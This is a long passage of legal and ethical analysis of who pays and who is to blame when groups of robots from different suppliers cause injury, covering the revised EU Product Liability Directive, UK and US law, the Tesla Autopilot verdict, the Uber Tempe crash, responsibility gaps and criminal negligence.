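Product liability in Europe is strict liability, which means the duty to compensate does not depend on proof of carelessness. The worker would have to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853, adopted in 2024) rewrote these rules and replaces a directive from 1985. Member states must put the new directive into national law by 9 December 2026.

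The new directive treats software as a product, even if it runs in the cloud. The coordinator is therefore a product and its supplier is a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. This is the most important rule for robot groups. A manufacturer's robots might be safe in a warehouse that has no other robots and still be defective if the manufacturer should have expected them to share crossings with another manufacturer's robots. Warnings in the manual can't make a defective product safe.

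The worker can claim against both the maker of a finished product and the maker of a defective component. Maker A is liable for a component's defects if it supplied the component or agreed to its connection. Making the connection technically possible is not enough, so a maker whose robot accepts messages in a standard format such as VDA 5050 isn't responsible for every coordinator that might send them. If A had sold the coordinator as part of its own system, the worker could claim against A for the coordinator's defects too.

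The operating company could also count as a manufacturer if it built the combined system for its own use, or if it substantially modified a product without the maker's agreement. This may not help the injured worker much, because workers' compensation law often protects her employer from lawsuits.

Under the directive, the coordinator supplier can't avoid liability by proving that its software was safe when first sold. That defence normally protects manufacturers against faults that arise later, but not against faults in updates they control or a lack of updates needed for safety. Nor does it cover faults in a digital service that the product needs in order to work, if the manufacturer controls that service. A manufacturer is not responsible for a poor internet connection, but a robot that becomes dangerous when it loses its connection may be defective.

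The supervisor's slow reaction also would not reduce what the manufacturers owe. When a defect and another person's act together cause the damage, the injured person can still recover full compensation from the manufacturer. Only the worker's own carelessness can reduce her claim, for example if she had climbed over a barrier to reach the aisle.

Manufacturers do not have to pay if the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement, or if nobody could have discovered it with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Member states may restrict the second defence for certain kinds of product. That defence would be weak in the warehouse case because researchers have studied deadlocks between robots for years.

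Under the directive, the worker can claim for her injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for her lost income. Whether she can claim for pain depends on national law. If the robot also crushed her phone, which she uses at work and at home, she could claim for that too. The operating company could not claim for its damaged shelves, because the directive compensates only people and excludes property used exclusively for work. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses, such as lost orders.

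The worker has three years to sue from the date she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on sale, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

### Proving a defect when every robot works

The worker can't inspect the coordinator. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the companies she is suing to hand over relevant evidence. They may have to compile it into a new document, which is useful when one record is spread across thousands of messages. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.

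If a company she is suing refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. It can also presume a defect if the machine lacks a legally required event log. Once the worker has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause injuries of that kind. Companies can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

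None of these presumptions clearly helps the worker injured in the warehouse, because the companies may hand over all the evidence and the third robot braked as it should have. She would then rely on another presumption, which covers cases that are excessively difficult to prove because of their technical complexity. She would only have to show that a defect was likely, and would not have to explain how the AI works.

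Even this can fail when the problem lies in the interaction. Suppose experts put the chance that the coordinator was defective at 45%, and the chances for A's and B's robots at 30% each. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one product was defective is

1 − 0.55 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.73

or 73%. But if "likely" means more than 50%, the worker can't show that any particular product was defective, and she could lose against all three companies. The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage, so national courts may set the bar at different heights.

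The worker's best approach is to focus on the coordinator. She could argue that its supplier knew how both makers' robots behaved and that people are entitled to expect a coordinator to handle that behaviour. The supplier would reply that the previous version's success at the crossing doesn't prove the new one defective, because a product is not defective merely because a better version exists. She would need to show that the new version was less safe than people are entitled to expect, not just less safe than the old one.

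Germany's new product liability law makes evidence easier to obtain. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will be able to order evidence from companies the claimant has not sued, including suppliers and software providers. The worker could sue only the coordinator supplier and still obtain maker B's logs, although B could refuse to reveal trade secrets. If B refused without good reason, it could face penalties, but the court would not presume that anyone's product was defective.

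### What the directive covers so far

The new rules apply only to products first sold or put into service after the deadline of 9 December 2026, regardless of when the accident happens. Almost every robot now working in a European warehouse therefore remains under the 1985 rules. Those rules left it unclear whether software supplied on its own counted as a product.

Unless product safety law sets a different test, an update can bring an older product under the revised EU Product Liability Directive only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. Routine updates don't count, so the directive is narrower than Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* suggests when it warns that a later "substantial modification or update" may bring an older product under the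 new rules.

An update that changes who decides at crossings might meet this test. The worker could then have a claim for the same accident against the coordinator supplier under the new rules and against the makers of robots bought in 2024 under the old rules.

National laws are also running late. About two months before the deadline, only Hungary and Croatia had finished their laws, 12 states had started and 13 had reported no significant progress, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Germany published its law on 27 October. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline, but on 4 December Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability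 Directive* (2026) reported that the government had not published a draft.

A directive generally can't impose duties on private companies until a country has put it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, the worker would have to sue under its existing law and ask the court to interpret that law in line with the directive as far as possible.

National laws will also differ. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the presumption for complex cases. That would help the worker, since ordinary difficulty in proving a defect would be enough to trigger the presumption.

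### The directive that the EU withdrew

The Product Liability Directive does not cover claims that the operating company was careless. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for such claims in 2022. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume a link between a company's carelessness and what its AI did. According to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026), the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025.

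Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly aims to prevent harm and does not give an injured person a general right to compensation. If a robot hits a visitor because the operating company drew a bad map, the visitor must still rely on national negligence law, without the directive's presumptions.

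### Product law in Britain and the United States

Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the old European rules. The Act covers robots, but it is uncertain whether it applies to a coordinator delivered over the internet. The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, wants the law to cover software and AI. It also proposes a presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases in which evidence is exceptionally hard to get. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, according to the Commission's page *Product liability*.

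These proposals would fit the warehouse well, but the Law Commission does not expect to publish its final report until late 2027, and Parliament would then have to pass a law. Northern Ireland is supposed to adopt the EU directive under its special trade arrangements, though Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress there as of September.

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. A claimant usually argues that the product left the factory with a fault, that its design was unsafe or that its warnings were inadequate. In many states, a claimant who challenges the design must show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. The coordinator's previous version could be strong evidence of such an alternative, because it sent one robot through the crossing first and evidently worked.

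Broad US rules on obtaining evidence before trial would also help the worker. Her main legal difficulty might be that the coordinator is software, because courts still disagree about when software counts as a product. If a court decided that the coordinator was not a product, she could still sue the supplier for negligence.

### Tesla's share of a fatal crash

In August 2025, a Miami jury had to divide responsibility for a crash between a driver and the car's manufacturer. The case involved one car rather than a group of robots, but the driver's role resembled a supervisor's. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of US reporting, describes the crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran through a red light and a stop sign at about 62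 miles per hour. It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver responsible for the rest. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Florida law generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla's part came to about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company and discourage others. This brought Tesla's total to about $243 million.

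Under the EU directive, a manufacturer in Tesla's position could owe the victims their entire loss, because another person's fault does not reduce its liability. It would then have to recover the driver's share from him. But many European countries don't award punitive damages, so the total could still be far lower than in Miami.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal court. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If the court based this limit on Tesla's $43 million share, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million.

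In September, the victims' side argued that the driver had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

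Each side's allies also disagree about the incentives that liability creates. Kang (2026) reports in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* that business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce warned that the verdict could stifle innovation. Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products. Both groups have a financial interest in the answer, and a single verdict is not evidence for either prediction.

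If the verdict stands, it will support the argument that a company can share responsibility for an accident even when the person in charge behaved very badly. The warehouse supervisor had a much better excuse than McGee, since she was watching 40 robots and had only ten seconds. A jury that assigned a third of the responsibility to a carmaker might assign considerably more to the companies in the warehouse case.

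### When one company can't pay

Suppose a court finds all three suppliers liable for the worker's 300,000 euros in damages and assigns 50% of the responsibility to the coordinator supplier, 30% to maker A and 20% to maker B. Maker B is insolvent and has no insurance.

Under joint liability (lawyers call it "joint and several"), the worker can demand the full amount from any of the liable companies, and the companies then settle up among themselves. Under separate liability, each company owes her only its own share. If the two solvent companies divide B's missing 60,000 euros in proportion to their own shares, the results are:

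| | Joint liability | Separate liability |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator supplier pays | €187,500 | €150,000 |
| Maker A pays | €112,500 | €90,000 |
| Maker B pays | €0 | €0 |
| Worker receives | €300,000 | €240,000 |

The EU directive requires joint liability, so the solvent companies carry the risk that another company can't pay. Some US states use joint liability, some use separate liability, and others combine the two according to the size of a company's share or the kind of loss.

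Joint liability can be harsh on a company with a small share. If the coordinator supplier were the insolvent company, maker B would have to pay 120,000 euros, twice its own share, because its robot waited at a crossing. But under separate liability the worker would recover only half of her losses, and she had even less control over the coordinator than maker B did. Maker B could also have asked to see the coordinator supplier's insurance before agreeing to work with it.

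Joint liability also helps the worker when a group's behaviour caused the accident, because she doesn't need to prove the exact split of liability between the companies. The companies have the logs and the engineers, so they are better placed to argue about percentages. However, joint liability doesn't help her unless she can prove that at least one solvent company is liable.

### How contracts move the cost

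The companies usually agree in advance who will pay these costs. Their contract may include an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse the other company for certain claims, or a cap on what one company owes the other.

Contract terms can change how much each company finally pays. Suppose the operating company in England pays the worker the full 300,000 euros, and a court would hold the coordinator supplier responsible for half. The operating company could normally seek 150,000 euros from the supplier under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* mentions for the similar case of the hospital trust. But if a valid contract caps the supplier's total liability to the operating company at one year's fee of 40,000 euros, the operating company bears the other 260,000.

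The worker never signed this contract, so the cap does not apply to her. The EU directive also forbids companies from using contracts to limit their liability to injured people. This is why The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) advises software companies not to rely on their terms of service to control this risk.

The directive allows one kind of waiver between companies. A manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product may agree not to reclaim the cost from that firm if the software proves defective. This protects software start-ups from a claim that could bankrupt them, and the injured person can still collect from the manufacturer. However, the firm that knows the code best may then have less to lose by skipping a test.

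A low cap has the same drawback. If the extra testing needed to prevent an accident costs a supplier 60,000 euros and its contract limits its loss to 40,000, the supplier has a financial reason to skip the testing, unless it expects the injured worker to sue it directly. An operating company with enough bargaining power should ask for a higher cap for injuries. It should also insist on advance notice of updates, the right to delay them, joint tests with every maker's robots, and access to all the logs after an accident.

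### Proposals for changing who pays

Some reformers would make the operating company strictly liable for any injury its robots cause. The injured person would then know whom to sue and would not have to identify a defect. Strict liability can also give the company a much stronger incentive to prevent injuries. Suppose closing the side aisle to robots costs 20,000 euros a year and reduces the annual chance of a 300,000-euro injury from 10% to 2%. Closing it prevents 24,000 euros of expected harm a year, so it is worth doing. But if injured people can prove carelessness only half the time, the company expects to save 12,000 euros and may leave the aisle open. Under strict liability, it would expect to save the full 24,000 and would close the aisle.

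The main objection to holding the operating company strictly liable is that it can't rewrite the coordinator. It can choose a better supplier, but it can reclaim money from a bad one only if its contracts allow this and it can prove what went wrong. Strict liability therefore moves the problem of proof from an injured worker to a company, which is an improvement but doesn't remove the problem.

Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi proposed a different rule in *Liability for Robots II* (2022). People who use robots and people injured by them would bear the cost of their own carelessness. If nobody was careless, the manufacturer would pay. This "manufacturer residual liability" gives manufacturers a reason to invest in safer designs even after meeting every existing standard, while the operating company still has a reason to train its supervisors.

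This rule works well with one robot and one manufacturer. In the warehouse, three companies are manufacturers, so the law would also need a way to split the residual cost among them. All three would have a reason to accuse the supervisor of carelessness, because they would pay nothing if the supervisor were found careless.

Compulsory insurance addresses the risk that the liable company may have no money. With it, maker B's insolvency would not have mattered. Insurers could also charge less to companies that test their updates, but they need accident records to set fair prices, and those are scarce for robot groups. Common-cause failures make these groups even harder to insure. If one update led to 100 injuries like the worker's on the same day, the claims would total 30 million euros. An insurer might exclude such events from its policies, which would leave people without cover when they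 most need it.

A compensation fund could pay injured people when they can't identify a liable company or when the liable company is insolvent. The EU directive allows member states to use such funds, preferably without public money. When the German parliament passed its new law, it asked the government in a non-binding resolution to examine a privately financed fund, according to A&O Shearman. It also asked about compulsory insurance for the representatives of manufacturers based outside the EU.

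A fund pays quickly, but it can weaken companies' incentive to be careful. If 1,000 companies contribute equally, a company that causes a 300,000-euro injury pays only 300 euros. Charging more to companies with bad records, or letting the fund reclaim its payments from whoever was at fault, would restore some of the incentive.

The most radical proposal is to make the robot or its coordinator a legal person that can be sued, as a company can. In a 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Such a person would have only as much money as someone had given it. If the coordinator held 50,000 euros and owed the worker 300,000, the worker would be 250,000 short, and the companies behind it might use its separate status to avoid paying the rest. Those companies also decide on testing and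 staffing, so they need a financial reason to decide well. An insurance policy would provide the same money without creating a new defendant.

For an accident like this one, the most practical combination is strict liability for the operating company, compulsory insurance, and a right to recover the cost from whichever supplier was responsible. Employees in countries with workers' compensation already have similar protection, though with lower payments. A visitor injured in the same aisle would gain far more, because visitors generally have no such scheme and would otherwise have to work out which of three companies to sue.

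## Who is to blame when no one person caused the harm?

Under strict liability, a company can owe an injured worker 300,000 euros even if everyone who worked for it was careful. The payment settles who bears the cost, but not whether anyone treated her badly or committed a crime.

### Paying, being to blame and being guilty

A person is morally to blame for a harm when others can fairly resent or criticise them for it. Causing the harm isn't enough. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a scientist who stumbles because a fly gets into her eye. She drops a tube of poison, and several colleagues die. She caused their deaths, but it would be unfair to blame her.

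A person is criminally guilty only if their conduct meets the legal definition of an offence. For serious offences, this normally includes a state of mind such as intention, recklessness or negligence. Compensation, blame and guilt often go together, but each can occur without the others:

| Case | Owes compensation | Morally to blame | Criminally guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company tests its robots thoroughly, but a hidden defect injures someone | Yes, under strict liability | No | No |
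| A manager ignores a warning that robots may block a fire exit, and by luck nobody gets hurt | No | Yes | Only if a safety law covers it |
| A firm breaks a safety rule without its director's knowledge, and the law punishes directors regardless of fault | No, if nobody suffers a loss | Perhaps not | Yes |

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, argued that some machines can cause harm for which it would be unjust to blame anyone. The argument of Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, has three steps:

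1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose a different course.
2. A machine that keeps learning while it works acts partly on experience that its makers and users did not give it. They therefore cannot predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
3. So neither its makers nor its users are to blame for what it does in that situation.

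When an ordinary product causes harm, people can tell who is to blame because they know what the product is supposed to do. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

When a learning machine causes harm, both its operator and its programmer can have an excuse. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground and records how hard each stretch was to cross. It later uses these records to choose a route and falls into a hole. The operator on Earth did not steer it there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the rover collected the misleading records itself, after landing.

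In one of Matthias's examples, which resembles a multi-robot system, a single program controls 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. No human could direct them all in real time. During a week-long conference on floor 34, the program learns to keep idle lifts there, and it has to adapt again when the conference ends. Because it learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable. The manufacturer may know how often they occur, but Matthias argues that a statistic cannot rule out any particular error and so doesn't settle who is responsible for it.

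### Does the argument hold for robot groups?

Robots in a group can surprise their makers even if none of the robots can learn. In the warehouse accident, two robots blocked each other because both followed a fixed rule to give way. Each maker could predict perfectly what its own robot would do, but not what the two would do together. If ten robots can each be in any of 20 situations, the group has 20^10, or about ten trillion, possible combinations, which is too many to test. The knowledge problem therefore also arises with conventional software, whose errors Matthias still attributes to the programmer.

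A company may fail to predict an accident that it could have predicted. Engineers can simulate fixed rules, and two robots that both give way are among the first cases a competent tester would try. A company that skips this test is at fault for its ignorance. People can also foresee a kind of accident without knowing when or where it will happen. Anyone who sends robots down an aisle where employees work can foresee that a robot may hit one of them.

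Whether anyone has control over a collision depends on when we look. Once two robots are a second from colliding, no person can intervene. But somebody chose their top speed, decided which aisles they could use and approved the latest update. A low speed limit reduces the harm from a collision even if nobody can predict which robots will collide.

A true gap in responsibility is still possible. Suppose a hospital's delivery robots and cleaning robots keep learning, within limits that their suppliers and the hospital have tested together. Over several months, the cleaning robots change their rounds to avoid the delivery robots and end up mopping one corridor just before the night shift arrives. A nurse slips. If nobody had reason to expect this change, it is hard to find anyone to blame. That excuse won't work after a second fall, because everyone now knows about the risk.

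### The problem of many hands

Long before machines could learn, philosophers worried about harms to which many people each contribute a little. They call this the problem of many hands. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody checked them, and the designers had not given the captain a warning light.

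Several people were to blame for that disaster, and it was difficult to work out who was responsible for what, and how much. In a responsibility gap, even a complete investigation would find nobody to blame. To test whether a robot accident involves such a gap, investigators can ask whether they would find a person who should have acted differently if they had every log and could interview everyone.

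In most multi-robot accidents, someone was probably at fault, but the blame is spread across several people or companies, which is known as the problem of many hands. In Orlando, someone put the drone show's centre in the wrong place, the pilot had not updated the geofence, and the crew was in a hurry. In the warehouse, the coordinator's supplier changed a rule without a joint test, and the operating company left an aisle where people pick by hand open to robots. The causes of the Wuhan outage and the Erith collision have not been published, but a secret or unknown cause is not evidence of a responsibility gap, in which no one is to blame.

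Longo describes how each party can pass the blame along. The designers can say they built only an early framework, the data scientists that they chose the best measures, the testers that they confirmed the system met its requirements, and the managers that they relied on expert advice. These statements may all be true, but they don't prove that everyone did enough.

A harder case arises when each contribution is small enough to be acceptable. Suppose a robot has one metre in which to stop and needs 60 centimetres in ideal conditions. Four teams look after its sensors, its brakes, its loads and the floor. Each may add up to 15 centimetres to the stopping distance, and each stays within its limit. The robot then needs

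60 + 4 × 15 = 120 centimetres

and hits someone. None of the teams broke its own rule. The person to blame, if there is one, is whoever had the job of adding up the four limits. If nobody had that job, the question becomes who should have created it, and in a multi-supplier system this will often be the integrator or the operating company.

### Accepting the risk

Critics of Matthias deny that a person must have control at the moment of the harm to be responsible for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares the user of an autonomous machine to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver can't control the car during the seizure, but is responsible because he knew the risk and chose to drive. An officer who arms a child soldier is likewise responsible for what the child does, despite being unable to control it.

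This reply is strong when a company puts robots to work despite a known danger. It is weaker for the passenger in a self-driving car, whom the chapter also considers responsible. A robotaxi passenger knows in general that cars can hit people, but can't inspect the software, change its settings or compare its error rates. The operating company can learn much more about the risk, and it earns money from taking it.

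Foreseeing a risk is also not enough to make a person blameworthy, because some risks are worth taking. Waymo can foresee that its cars will injure someone. If they injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers, as the evidence suggests, putting them on the road may still be the right decision. The chapter allows for this by defining a responsible person as a candidate for blame or punishment, who may not deserve either. This definition answers Matthias's claim that there is no suitable candidate, but it does little to settle who did wrong.

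A company that takes a justified risk may still owe compensation. In a discussion of strict liability, Turner's *Responsibility for AI* cites the legal scholar Tony Honoré, who called this "outcome responsibility". People who seek a gain must bear the cost of the risks that come with it. This is a good reason to make the operating company pay, but not to resent its staff.

The chapter also concedes that a gap may exist when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. The nurse who slips in the hospital would be an example.

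### Blaming a group, or naming a person in advance

A company can know things that none of its employees knows. One department may know that maker A's robots always give way, and another may know the same about maker B's. If nobody has put the two facts together, no individual could have predicted that the robots would deadlock when they met, but the company had all the information needed to predict it. A company can also set policies, respond to criticism and change how it works. These are reasons to blame the company itself for having no procedure that brings the facts together.

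Collective responsibility works less well across companies. If two robot makers and a coordinator supplier have never dealt with each other, they have no shared way to make decisions, so calling them one blameworthy group adds little. Collective responsibility could also let individuals escape blame. A manager who ignored a clear warning should still be criticised, even if the whole company was badly organised.

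People can close part of the gap by accepting responsibility before anything goes wrong. The hospital could name one person who is responsible for how all its robots behave together. That person would have a duty to look for dangerous combinations and could fairly be blamed for failing to do so. In *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Asaro (2016) argues that people must be able to understand the risks they are taking on and have some means of managing them to be held legally liable. The same condition applies here. The hospital would be setting up the named person to take unfair blame if they couldn't delay an update or see both suppliers' test results.

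Blaming the robots would not help. According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, blame makes sense only if it can affect the one being blamed, and it can't affect today's machines.

### Would a gap matter?

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a responsibility gap, where nobody is to blame for a harm, would not necessarily be a moral problem. Blame can prevent future harm and express respect for the victim, but engineers can often prevent further harm by repairing the system, and a funeral can also express respect.

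The argument about repair works only if someone will pay for the repair and admit that it is necessary. A company that nobody can hold to account may prefer to keep quiet. Victims may also want an explanation. Longo, drawing on work by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, distinguishes having no one to blame from having no one who can explain to the people affected, or to the public, what happened. The passengers stranded in Wuhan had good reason to expect an explanation even if no one had behaved badly.

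Longo also lists a gap that exists before any accident, when nobody is sufficiently aware, able or motivated to prevent the harm. This gap is the most useful one to consider for robot groups, because a company can close it by giving someone the job of preventing the harm.

Matthias has since emphasised the power of companies. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling firms like Google and Apple and the rich "who can afford to ignore every rule".

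### One person and 100 robots

Engineers can also try to design systems so that responsibility gaps don't arise. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions. Under the *tracking* condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the *tracing* condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one person who helped design or operate the system. That person must understand what the system can do and recognise their own responsibility for its effects.

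A system can give the right answers for a long time without tracking the right facts. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven describe software that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. To test tracking, engineers therefore have to change the situation and check whether the system's behaviour changes for the right reason.

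Suppose one supervisor is responsible for 100 delivery robots in a hospital. In an eight-hour shift, the supervisor has an average of 4.8 minutes for each robot, so constant attention can't provide the control. Tracking doesn't require it, because the robots may respond to reasons that designers and managers built in beforehand. Engineers could test changes such as these:

- A fire alarm sounds, and the robots leave the escape routes.
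- The supervisor marks a medicine as urgent, and robots with laundry let it pass.
- Someone kneels behind a trolley, and the nearest robot slows down.

The tests must cover the group as well as each robot, because the group can fail to respond to a good reason even when every robot in it does. For example, when the alarm sounds, all 100 robots might correctly leave the escape routes and then gather in the lobby, where they block the main entrance.

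The tracing condition is harder to meet. The supervisor understands the screen, the supplier's engineer understands the coordinator, and a hospital manager knows which corridors patients use. If none of them understands how the robots as a group could harm a patient, the condition isn't met. A log that attributes a decision to "robot 37" doesn't solve the problem, because the condition requires a person. The hospital would need to give someone, not necessarily the supervisor, access to all three kinds of knowledge.

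The two conditions are better as a design standard than as a way to assign blame after an accident. They don't specify how many situations a system must handle correctly, or whose reasons should take priority when a manager wants faster deliveries and a nurse wants a clear corridor. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven also acknowledge that a system can track its designers' reasons perfectly even when those reasons are bad.

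### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility is unclear, blame often falls on the person closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human who had limited control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Elish's first case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Control room workers switched off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and part of its core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, so the workers had to infer it from the level in another tank, and they got it wrong. Managers had also ignored repeated problems with the filters where the accident began.

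A supervisor of many robots is in a similar position. The company chooses what appears on the screen, how many robots each person watches, and how quickly they must answer. But after an accident, the log may contain one clear human mistake, such as a wrong click, and thousands of software decisions that are hard to interpret.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Responsibility should have been easier to assign here than in a group of robots, because there was only one car and it had its own human monitor.

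According to the NTSB's investigation, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test software was driving.

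Vasquez looked up from her phone about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the severity of the crash, and it named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. Uber had reduced the staff in each car from two people to one about five months before the crash, and managers rarely checked the videos of drivers at work. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

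Prosecutors dropped their criminal investigation of Uber in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB announced these findings. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She was the only person a court punished. Uber, which was not convicted, settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum and sold its self-driving business in 2020.

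Bo (2024), in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, sees the case as typical of a tendency to hold the users of autonomous vehicles responsible rather than their developers. Elish also opens her article with the case, though she wrote before Vasquez's plea.

The crumple zone describes how blame was divided in Tempe better than it describes Vasquez's conduct. She had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and only one car to watch, so she had much more control than the workers at Three Mile Island. It was fair to blame her for looking at a phone, but much less fair that nobody at Uber faced charges for creating a job in which inattention was so likely and so dangerous.

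To find out whether a supervisor is being blamed for someone else's failure, we can imagine a competent, attentive person in the same position. In Tempe, that person would probably have prevented the death or at least made the crash less severe. In the warehouse, where the supervisor had ten seconds and 39 other robots, the same person would often have failed, so most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the job.

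### What criminal negligence requires

A prosecutor must prove more than a bad outcome. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, distinguishes two relevant states of mind. A person is *reckless* if they consciously disregard a substantial risk. They are *negligent* if they should have noticed a substantial and unjustifiable risk but didn't, and the failure was a gross departure from reasonable care. An ordinary lapse that would justify compensation may therefore not be a crime.

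The prosecutor must also show that this person's conduct caused the harm. The basic test is that the harm would not have happened without it. In a robot group, too many people meet this test. The programmer's rule, the manager's map and the supervisor's delay were each necessary for the worker to be harmed.

Bo argues that a programmer should answer only for risks that they could understand and foresee, and only if preventing those risks was part of their job. It would be unjust to convict a programmer at maker A for the deadlock if they wrote a reasonable rule for giving way and never learned that maker B used the same one.

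Bo also suggests that faulty communication between vehicles, or bad data from another vehicle, may lie beyond any single programmer's control. That is plausible for someone who programs one car's steering, but less so for people who write a coordinator, because handling late or false messages from robots is central to their work. If they released the software knowing that a lost message could send two drones to the same landing pad, the fact that the drones had different owners would be a poor defence.

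Managers are often better candidates for prosecution than programmers or supervisors, because they can both know about a danger and have the power to reduce it. Suppose an engineer emails a manager to warn that one person can't answer the alerts from 40 robots, and the manager deletes the email and adds ten more robots. If a missed alert then leads to a death, the manager may have been reckless. If no one warned the manager, but any competent manager would have measured the workload, failing to measure it could be negligent.

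A supervisor who watches a film during a shift may also be criminally negligent, but one who misses an alert while dealing with another alert usually isn't. *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* (2024), an overview of criminal law and robots, points out that courts will have to decide what they can realistically expect from supervisors who no longer understand the machines they oversee. It also reports a finding by Janneke de Snaijer, a legal researcher, that Swiss law requires surgeons to use new technology to improve their work but holds them accountable for surgical robots to an unreasonable degree. A robot supervisor can face the same problem if an employer requires them to trust the coordinator and a court later punishes them for doing so.

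### Offences for companies

If every individual's failure is too small for a conviction, a serious failure by the whole company may go unpunished. This happened after the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster. The ferry company, by then called P&O European Ferries, stood trial for manslaughter in 1990, but the case collapsed. To convict a company, English law required a senior person to be personally guilty, and the court would not add together the failures of several people instead.

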